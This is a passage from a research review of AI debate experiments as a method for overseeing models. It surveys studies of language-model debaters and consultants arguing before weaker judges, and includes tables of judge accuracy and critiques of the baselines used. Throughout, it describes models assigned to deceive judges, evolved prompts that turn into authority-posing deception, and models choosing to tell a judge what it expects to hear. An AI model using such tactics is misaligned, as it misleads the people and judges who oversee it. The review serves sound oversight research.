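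The remaining explanation, and the most plausible of the three, is the judges' access to the story. Carro and colleagues describe the change between 2022 and 2023 mainly in these terms. Judges who can look through the text may pay little attention to debaters who might be lying because, unlike judges without it, they have something else to go on. But nobody has given the same human debates to some judges with the story and to others without it. The two-turn study came close, because its pilot judges first answered without the passage, but Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to select judges and set time limits, and everyone had the passage in their main comparison. Lack of time can't be the whole reason the arguments failed to help, because judges in the two-turn study had five minutes, not the 90 seconds that Michael and colleagues cite for both earlier studies.

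The 2023 study also had harder questions, more experienced debaters, and regular sessions in which participants discussed their mistakes. Any of these could have contributed.

### What a quotation can settle

The studies support the claim that two people arguing for opposite answers can help a third person find the relevant evidence in a text they have not read. Judges of human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, which is encouraging for questions whose evidence is in a text too large for anyone to read.

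In one respect, these debates came closer to the complexity argument than the pixel game did. The debaters could narrow a dispute, as they did from Pashkov's motives to an invoice on a car seat, and the judge could rely on the quotation at the end. But the judges were still limited more by missing information than by ability, and the honest side could find its evidence by reading a story of ordinary length. Michael and colleagues saw no serious problem with obfuscated arguments, which had defeated the honest side in the physics debates. In a story, a debater who can't find the flaw in a long argument may still find a sentence that contradicts its conclusion.

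Because the researchers assigned the sides, the results do not show whether debaters would choose to argue for the truth. The stories were fiction, so judges had no prior beliefs about them to overcome. Debaters could also always point to a passage, whereas Michael and colleagues list knowledge learned from many examples among the things that debate may be unable to draw out.

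## Language models debating about a text the judge cannot see

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in the 2023 study, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues soon ran a similar test, again hiding the story from the judge, but with more elaborate prompts and many more judgments. Both human and model judges did clearly better with debate than with consultancy. Judges also tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which matters for the 2018 proposal because it rewards debaters for persuading the judge.

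### Copies of a model arguing over a story

Khan and colleagues took their questions from the science fiction stories in QuALITY, which are typically about 7,000 tokens long. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that most hurried readers had got wrong. In the main test, both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. GPT-4-Turbo was also the best of the model judges, and as a judge it differed from the debaters only in not being able to see the story.

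Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both copies wrote about 100 words without seeing what the other was writing. They were prompted to open with enough context for someone who hadn't read the story, then attack the opponent's case, then answer the opponent's attack. They could plan in private notes that the judge never saw. A program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked it verified or unverified. Consultants also had three rounds but wrote twice as many words in each, so judges read about the same amount in both formats.

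Khan and colleagues chose 21 paid workers as the human judges from a group of 30, based on how often the workers agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They avoided selecting for accuracy, because a developer would have no right answers to compare verdicts against on questions that nobody can check. In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
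|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The last column gives the ceiling for each kind of judge. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model judge's unaided accuracy and its ceiling. The ceiling for people is less certain, because the 89% comes from earlier readers of QuALITY's harder questions, and Khan's team expected people to do better on questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. If the true ceiling is close to 100%, debate closed about 70% of the gap for people. Their unaided accuracy of 60% was measured on a separate set of questions, because a person who has judged one question about a story already knows something about the story when judging another. That set had only 24 questions, so the baseline is rough, but a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain a gain of 28 points.

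Judges were ten points more accurate in debate than the 2023 judges of GPT-4, but about equally accurate in consultancy. Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a sentence from the story that would have settled the question. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

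People who judged debates were also somewhat underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident. In debates without judge questions, a developer who kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence would keep 65% of them, and 94% of those would be right. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question raised accuracy to 95–98%. Each person had read a separately generated debate, so some of that gain may come from using several debates as well as several judges. Model judges were overconfident. Some reversed their verdict when the experimenters swapped the order of the two answers, and were more than 98% confident both times.

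### What checked quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues tested debates with only quotations and debates with only arguments to see which part helped the judge. Without the quotation system, the model judge became less accurate because the dishonest debater could make things up. With quotations alone, the judge was more accurate than in the full debate. Parrish and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges in 2022. Khan's team kept the arguments because they make a debate easier for people to follow, but most of the human judges surveyed said they relied mainly on the quotations. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from two opponents searching the same text for evidence.

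Checking quotations helps only if the judge trusts verified quotations more than unverified ones. Early versions of the model judge believed both equally readily, and Khan's team had to rewrite the judge's instructions before it discounted the unverified ones. They expect debate to need verifiable evidence in other fields too, such as experimental data in physics. Otherwise, they argue, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge could not tell that it was invented.

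A small experiment from 2026 gave the judge a less reliable check. The experimenter had a model write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It could not read the description, but it could check a limited number of claims with another copy of the larger model, which had the description and replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

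| Claims the judge could check | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| smaller judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The larger judge got about 30 of 318 debates wrong when it could check two claims, compared with six when it could check none. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates.

The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without the checking model but wrong with it. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the checking model had rejected a true or nearly true claim from the honest side. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the checking model should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no". In about 80% of the smaller judge's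 new mistakes, the judge had confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side and then accepted that side's conclusion.

These results are compatible with what Khan's team found about quotations. Their program compared every quotation with the text word for word. The 2026 judge had to choose which claims to check, and the model that checked them made mistakes. A developer would be more likely to have the second kind of check, since few disputes outside reading comprehension can be settled by checking whether certain words appear in a document.

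The results in the column with no checks fit less well with the claim that debate needs verified evidence. The larger judge was right 98% of the time although it could verify nothing, so the liars failed to invent a convincing alternative. They may have been poor liars, since nobody had selected their arguments for persuasiveness. The judge may also have guessed some answers from their wording, because the experimenter didn't measure how often it would pick the right answer without a debate.

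### Turning wins into ratings

Khan and colleagues wanted a measure of debating skill that a developer could use without knowing the right answers. They started with the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the researchers had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping sides, and averaged the results.

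A win rate depends on the opponent. To put all the debaters on one scale, they used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should beat the second with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater is expected to win 50% of debates against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points and 76% with a lead of 200. A program then finds the ratings that best fit the observed win rates. Khan's team set Claude 2.1, a model from Anthropic, at zero. On that scale, their best version of GPT-4-Turbo scored 141 on average across three model judges, and a version of the older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored −60. The formula predicts that this version of GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between the two.

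Ratings like these can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. When Khan's team let debaters write more, the debaters' ratings rose because the model judge favoured long arguments. The team therefore rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

Two methods made the debaters more persuasive. In best-of-N, the debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, read each version next to a placeholder reply from the opponent and estimated how likely it was to side with the debater. The version with the highest estimate went into the debate. In critique and revision, a model that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, a second model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft. Best-of-N worked better, though for GPT-4-Turbo its benefit levelled off at about 16 versions.

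Combining these methods with four models gave 20 debaters, which competed in a tournament on 291 questions. Khan and colleagues then gave each debater two more ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. The first was higher, and the gap was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, the model judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

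### Two debaters and one consultant

In a debate between copies of the same model, judge accuracy depends on the gap between the model's rating when it argues for right answers and its rating when it argues for wrong ones. If these ratings are 100 and 0, the formula gives the honest copy a 64% chance of winning, so judge accuracy is 64%. If selection adds 150 points to the first rating and 50 to the second, the gap grows to 200 and accuracy rises to 76%. If selection adds the same number of points to both, accuracy stays at 64%, however persuasive the debaters become, and if it adds more to the second, accuracy falls.

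Because a consultant has no opponent, it can win more often on both sides while the judge becomes less accurate. Let *c* be the chance that it persuades the judge when defending the right answer and *w* the chance when defending the wrong one. Since it defends each half the time, judge accuracy is ½*c* + ½(1 − *w*). With *c* at 80% and *w* at 40%, accuracy is 70%. If selection raises *c* to 90% and *w* to 70%, accuracy drops to 60%. Khan and colleagues found that as they selected more heavily, consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and judges became less accurate.

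The researchers suggest that the models already defended right answers well because their developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, so they had more room to improve at deception. The same should have been true of the debaters, but the honest debaters gained more, probably because a debater can quote the passage its opponent left out.

Some of the contrast follows from the rules of the two games. If a consultant wins 80% of the time on average, judge accuracy can be at most 70%, which happens when the consultant always wins when arguing for the right answer and wins 60% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. Two copies of a debater always split the wins between them, so making both more persuasive doesn't limit accuracy in this way. The decline in consultancy is therefore less informative about truth than it might appear, and less informative than the rise in debate, which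 the rules did not guarantee.

### From better verdicts to honest debaters

Khan and colleagues call their result weak evidence about what happens when debaters argue as well as possible. Their paper's title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, suggests a stronger claim, that training models to win debates would make them truthful.

The most persuasive debaters also used more genuine quotations, preferred longer ones, and invented fewer. A judge might be more accurate with these debaters simply because they found and copied evidence more reliably. Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy with the model judge also rose when the same model had more versions of each argument to choose from. But the rise was less clear when the model selecting the arguments was different from the judge, so selection may work partly by fitting the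 arguments to one judge's preferences.

For human judges, there is little sign that selection itself helped. Before the main test, Khan's team ran several smaller experiments with GPT-4 models, one with no selection and others with best-of-N or critiques. In these experiments and the main test, people who read debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time. The figure for the main test, which used the most selection, was 88%. The experiments used different questions, so the variation could hide a small effect. In a small replication for a course on AI alignment, Fleming also found that debate helped when nobody had optimised the debaters for persuasion.

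In a further experiment with 519 verdicts, people were less accurate when judging debates by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. But their accuracy was very similar for the two models, although the models' ratings were 139 points apart. Model judges and people are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things.

The experimenters also assigned the sides, though neither debater's prompt revealed which answer was right. Khan's team found that telling the dishonest debater to deceive the judge made the judge more accurate, because the debater would then admit that it was defending the wrong answer. Even with identical prompts, debaters sometimes conceded when defending wrong answers, which made it easy for the judge to choose correctly. The team therefore chose their prompts by Elo rating rather than judge accuracy.

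Mester's *Arguing for the Truth?* reports the same behaviour in a small project in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In mathematics and physics debates, some debaters abandoned the answers they were assigned to defend, and one wrote, "It would be unethical to argue for an incorrect answer." Defending the right answer gave an advantage of 0.34 to 19.16 percentage points, depending on the model and question set, but each set had only 25 questions. An advantage that comes from a model's reluctance to lie could disappear in a model without that reluctance, or after training that rewards only wins.

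Khan's experiments show that right answers won more often with these models and these stories. They couldn't test whether a debater would learn to choose right answers, because the debaters were assigned their answers and weren't trained during the experiments. Best-of-16 sampling would also almost never find a trick the model uses once in a million attempts, whereas training could make such a trick common by rewarding it.

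### Evolving strategies to win or to inform

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared selection for persuasion with selection for truth. They evolved the instructions that told the debaters how to argue and left the models unchanged. They started with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Some were as simple as "You use logical deduction to win debates" or "You lie". The debaters, the judge and the model that wrote new instructions all came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters. As before, only the debaters could read the QuALITY story.

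In each of 20 generations, the instructions competed, the worse half of each family was discarded, and a model wrote variations on the rest. In the persuasion runs, an instruction's rating depended on how often it won. In the truth runs, two instructions were paired as a team, and the team's rating depended on how often the judge chose the right answer, adjusted for the question's difficulty.

Reedi and colleagues then measured how much accuracy dropped from the questions used for selection to new ones. A large drop means the instructions suited the selection questions too closely. The table gives the drop in percentage points for the smallest and largest sets of questions. A negative number means accuracy was higher on the new questions.

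| Model size | 3 questions, persuasion | 3 questions, truth | 100 questions, persuasion | 100 questions, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −2.3 | 11.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 32 billion | 1.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72 billion | −7.1 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

They also tried sets of five and ten questions, and counted persuasion as better in 10 of the 12 conditions. They conclude that competing to persuade teaches reasoning that carries over better to new questions.

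The numbers support a narrower claim. Selection for winning never uses the right answers, so it has little opportunity to memorise them, and we should expect only a small drop on new questions. A small drop doesn't imply high accuracy either, though Reedi's team report that the persuasion runs often matched or exceeded the truth runs on new questions. Each set has only three questions, so the result depends heavily on which ones were chosen. The 7.1-point improvement for the largest model counts in favour of persuasion, but the new questions may just have been easier. The runs also differed in more than what they rewarded, because the persuasion runs evolved single instructions and asked for more persuasive ones, while the truth runs evolved pairs and asked for more truthful ones.

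Reedi and colleagues agree with Khan's team on the main question. In a run with the smallest model and ten questions, instructions with higher ratings also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation probably looks stronger because it includes a family of instructions that the experimenters deliberately kept bad.

The evidence on honesty is less reassuring. In an example run with 100 questions, rational instructions led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The deceptive instructions had grown from a few words into paragraphs telling the debater to pose as a leading authority and claim overwhelming support among experts. The debaters' and judge's prompts included no quotation check to constrain such claims.

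A debater can use these tactics while defending the right answer, so debaters told to deceive can do well even if right answers usually win. Judge accuracy may therefore rise while the arguments become less honest. Khan's ratings, which separate right answers from wrong ones, would not reveal this. Reedi and colleagues recommend against optimising for persuasion alone.

### Arguing for what a model believes

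A debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it, and might then defend it as sincerely as its opponent defends the right one, yet experiments with assigned sides treat that debater as the liar. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own*, therefore measured models' beliefs before the debates. They used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no agreed right answer, so they could measure persuasiveness but not the judge's accuracy. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was a weaker model than the debaters, but no text was hidden from it.

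The team asked four models 300 questions, repeating each question five times and then asking it in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer to both wordings. Consistency is a rough test of belief, as the team acknowledge, but a more reliable one than asking a debater which side it would like.

Before some of the debates, the models read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with their own view. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, might be told that the judge was vindictive. All four models then often chose to defend the view they expected the judge to hold. With no description of the judge, they rarely departed from their own view. The actual judge had instructions to be objective, so these choices show what the models expected to work. This behavior also raises a problem for debates in which the debaters pick their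 own answers, since a debater trying to win may pick whatever the judge already believes.

All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own view. Consultants also won more often when they did so, so the advantage didn't depend on having an opponent. Carro and colleagues take this to support the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The higher ratings may instead reflect the easier side of the question and have little to do with sincerity. In the study's debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, no matter which models were arguing. Many of the questions have an answer that most people and most models would accept, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. On these questions, a model that defends its own view is also defending the judge's.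 Separating the two explanations would require questions on which the debater and the judge disagree.

The team also found contrary evidence when it gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. If developers had rewarded arguments for these qualities instead of for winning, they would have favoured the insincere ones in this case.

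The experiment also supports keeping Khan's rule that both debaters write at the same time. When one debater replied to the other within each round, the debater who went second won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models.

### Questions without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues had first tried debate on questions that the judge could see in full. In these tests, described in an appendix, GPT-4 both debated and judged on ten public question sets. Debate beat the best simpler method, such as letting the model reason step by step alone, on only one set, which covered popular misconceptions. On very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to build a convincing case.

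A weaker judge did not change the result. Claude 2 answered general knowledge questions no better after reading debates between copies of GPT-4 than it did on its own. Khan's team suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit. The judge could also ignore the debaters and rely on its own knowledge. The team recommended trying again with more capable judges.

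## Language models debating when the judge sees the whole task

When Khan and colleagues let the judge read the whole question, debate rarely helped, but in most of those tests the judge was the same model as the debaters. Later experiments kept the question visible and used weaker judges. This setup is closer to the theorem's than debates about stories the judge can't read, because the theorem's judge lacks only computing power. Debate has helped some weak judges a good deal and others not at all, and the gain depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

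### Nine tasks and four judges

In their 2024 tests, Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine question sets and gave each question two possible answers. In three of the sets, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. This text is an article in QuALITY, a Wikipedia article in the second set, and an expert's explanation in the third, which contains very hard science questions. In the other six sets, the judge sees everything the debaters see. Five of these contain only text: exam questions, school mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, and the hard science questions without the explanation. The sixth includes images.

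Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, each defending an assigned answer. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Overall, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every kind of task. Debate compared less favourably with direct answering. The table covers the eight text sets.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, everything visible |
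|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant either.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Of the two most informative judges, one showed a small gain and the other a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain is also weak evidence, because with four judges a result that strong would occur by chance about one time in seven.

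Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three, and about as accurate when the debaters submitted their first draft as when they picked the most persuasive of four. Kenton and colleagues call both findings mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, since picking the best draft is a stand-in for training. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either had no significant effect or made them less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge that works through the problem itself pays less attention to the stronger debaters.

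More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as in Khan's experiments, but mainly when the article was hidden from the judge. On questions where the judge could see the text, five debaters of very different ability had similar ratings and led to similar accuracy, because the judge depended less on what they told it.

The logic puzzles come closest to the small claims that the theorem requires. Each puzzle is a question about whether a conclusion follows from a list of statements, such as "Fae is a cat". The wrong answer is a copy of the correct chain of reasoning with some statements negated, so the honest debater only has to point to a false step. Kenton and colleagues read 12 puzzle debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw.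 In those cases the debaters had narrowed the dispute as the theorem requires, but the judge was wrong about the remaining claim.

They also read 12 wrong verdicts on questions about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had found a reading that suited its answer, much as the debaters in the physics puzzles had done with "the iceberg".

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges performed poorly partly because they had little training in judging debates. Developers train and test models on answering questions, but seldom on weighing two opposed arguments. Kenton and colleagues suggest training models to judge debates, and *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* recommends the same based on its experiments with images.

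### A fair opponent for debate

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Half the time, the judge hears only the consultant's case for the wrong answer, whereas a judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer too. Debate could beat consultancy for this reason alone.

The main argument for keeping the baseline, in which the consultant is assigned an answer, is that it represents the worst case Michael and colleagues had in mind, a model trained to convince raters who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Current models mostly prefer right answers because of their earlier training, and assigning the answer keeps that preference from making consultancy look better than it would in that worst case. But it also makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer far more often than a current model would choose to.

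Fabien Roger proposed the alternative, open consultancy, in March 2024. Kenton and colleagues tested it alongside open debate by sorting transcripts they already had. They kept the consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it gave when asked directly. In the debates, they treated the debater arguing for that answer as having chosen its side. The model's own answer was right most often on questions with a hidden article (88%) and least often on questions with images (71%).

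Judges tended to believe an open consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were slightly less likely to accept a right answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one. These effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge on visible questions. Weaker judges were less accurate overall with open debate than with open consultancy.

Two judges can have the same overall accuracy but approve different numbers of wrong answers, which matters in training if approval earns a reward. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who approves all 100 answers is right 80% of the time and rewards 20 wrong answers. A judge who approves 68 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones is also right 80% of the time, but rewards only eight wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one,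 because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a rejected right answer merely goes unrewarded. By that standard, open debate did better than open consultancy in 2024, even where its overall accuracy was lower.

### Measuring the incentive to be right

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) agree that assigned consultancy is too weak, but they think open consultancy depends too much on the honesty of current models, which future systems may not share.

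They also argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, because a judge who always believes a truthful model scores well without overseeing anything. On a sample of school mathematics problems, a judge who trusted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of answer would have been right more than 90% of the time.

They propose a measure called the agent score difference, which is how much more reward a model would earn by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Let *r* be the probability that the judge gives the right answer when the model argues for it, and *w* the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer when the model argues for that. The version they use for their results is 2(*r* − *w*). It equals 0 for a judge who believes everything (*r* = *w* = 1) and 2 for a judge who always recognises the truth (*r* = 1, *w* = 0).

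They tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives their scores and also expresses them as the gap between *r* and *w* in percentage points.

| What the judge had | Score | Gap between *r* and *w* |
|---|---|---|
| no help | 1.24 | 62 |
| one argument for one answer | 1.23 | 61 |
| consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28–0.37 | 14–18 |
| debate | 1.37–1.42 | 68–71 |

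Debate gave the model the strongest incentive to be right, but it improved on the unaided judge by less than ten points. Consultancy's poor result is more striking. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that a judge is easier to manipulate when it can ask questions. But the instructions also differed. Consultants were told that their only goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while the models that gave a single argument had milder instructions.

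If consultancy can make a judge do worse than with no help, a large lead over consultancy is a poor measure of how much debate helps. The size of the lead also depends on how the experimenter prompts the consultant.

The new measure also has a weakness, because it compares models told to defend the right answer with models told to defend the wrong one. A model that had learned to deceive through training might argue quite differently.

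### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied the question again with newer models and harder tasks. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set, where an answer must exactly match a hidden grid.

A proposer writes a solution, and a critic running on the same model reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy with the same solution. The main complaint about assigned consultancy is that the consultant may have to defend an answer it did not choose, and this comparison avoids that problem.

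Elasky and colleagues measured the judges with macro-F1 because accuracy favours judges who approve nearly everything. For each of the labels "correct" and "incorrect", F1 is twice the number of solutions that rightly received the label, divided by the sum of the number that received it and the number that should have. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

Macro-F1 separates the two judges from the earlier example, who were both right 80% of the time. The judge who approves all 100 answers has an F1 of 2 × 80 / (100 + 80) = 0.89 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. The other judge approves 76 answers, of which 68 are correct, and rejects 24, of which 12 are incorrect. Its F1 is 2 × 68 / (76 + 80) = 0.87 for "correct" and 2 × 12 / (24 + 20) = 0.55 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.71.

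The table shows the five pairs. The gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and open consultancy, with one point equal to 0.01. The last column gives, first for consultancy and then for debate, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
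| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not, although the test could have missed a real gain of 3 to 5 points. Debate raised plain accuracy by 7.6 points for the large Qwen pair and by about 11 points for each logic pair.

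When Elasky and colleagues showed the judge a solution and added only the critic's opening message, the Qwen judge approved 35 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and the Gemini judge about 20 fewer. The Opus judge rejected too many right solutions on its own, and the critic's message raised its approval of them by 33 points.

These gains are measured against a baseline that varies. Elasky and colleagues reran the judging for the large Qwen pair with simpler judge instructions, with a stronger judge, and with both.

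| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scored about the same every time, while consultancy kept improving. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and find a concrete input on which the solution fails. The smaller judge seems to have applied them too strictly and rejected correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues accept 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the logic puzzles with simpler instructions, so it is unclear how much of those gains would remain.

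Extra computation does not explain the programming result. Giving the judge two independent consultants, each with its own solution, made no significant difference for the large Qwen pair and made the small pair's judge worse.

Faulty answer keys can also distort experiments like these. In an earlier experiment on a popular set of programming tasks, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the solutions that the answer key marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the tasks. One task asked for a value for every day in a range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the task's test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote solutions with ten, the judge approved them, and the answer key counted the approvals as mistakes. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

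### Why two judges gained nothing

All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this can't explain why only some pairs gained. Elasky and colleagues point instead to the gap between the critic and the judge. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two pairs, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the small Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither had much to add.

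A second proposed condition is that the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. With a critic present, it mostly summarised what each side had written. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a judge needs both.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics and put more weight on the judge's ability. They now describe a threshold of ability, different for each kind of task, above which a judge can use a critic. This fits the results for the gpt-oss pair, which gained from debate in mathematics but not in programming.

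The gap between critic and judge is more useful than the threshold for predicting how much a judge will gain. On the programming problems, a judge that could solve 59% gained nothing and one that could solve 65% gained a lot, but on the logic puzzles a judge that could solve only 13% also gained a lot. A developer therefore can't locate the threshold from the solve rate. The gap can be measured beforehand on problems with known answers, as the May paper recommends. A threshold alone would also suggest that stronger judges benefit more, but upgrading the Qwen judge cut the gain from 14.0 points to 3.3.

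The two explanations are compatible if debate helps judges of middling ability, who can follow the critic but are worse than it at finding mistakes. That would be a problem for scalable oversight, because as debaters improve and the judge stays the same, the critic's advantage at finding mistakes grows, but its objections may also become too hard for the judge to check.

The June results also show how much depends on the baseline. The table gives macro-F1 for four versions of the task.

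| Task and debaters | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| logic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| programming, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| programming, gpt-oss-120B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| programming, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
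| mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| mathematics, gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five gains in these eight rows. One is gpt-oss in mathematics, where debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the same judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. Debate came out ahead of consultancy there because the consultant had persuaded the judge to approve wrong answers. Full debate gained 15 to 19 points over the solution alone in the three pairs that had already done well in May, and about 5 points for the large Qwen pair in mathematics. In the remaining four rows it gained at most one point, and in one of them it lost five.

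Mathematics is also the task with the least trustworthy scores. Elasky and colleagues had left it out in May because a final answer can be right even when a crucial step is unproven. In one of their examples, the critic accepted such a step without checking it, and the answer key still marked the solution correct.

### One critique instead of a debate

The speeches after the critic's first message added little. In the pairs that gained in May, judges gave the same verdict with or without them 94–99% of the time. For labelling answers, Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend the shorter sequence of one solution, one critique and a verdict. They leave open whether longer debates would be useful in training.

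In the complexity argument, a solution followed by one critique is a game of two statements, and reaching PSPACE requires much longer exchanges. None of these experiments found a benefit from longer exchanges, possibly because of the tasks they used. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who also found no effect of length, point out that the theory predicts a benefit only for problems too hard to settle in a short exchange, and school mathematics problems are probably not that hard.

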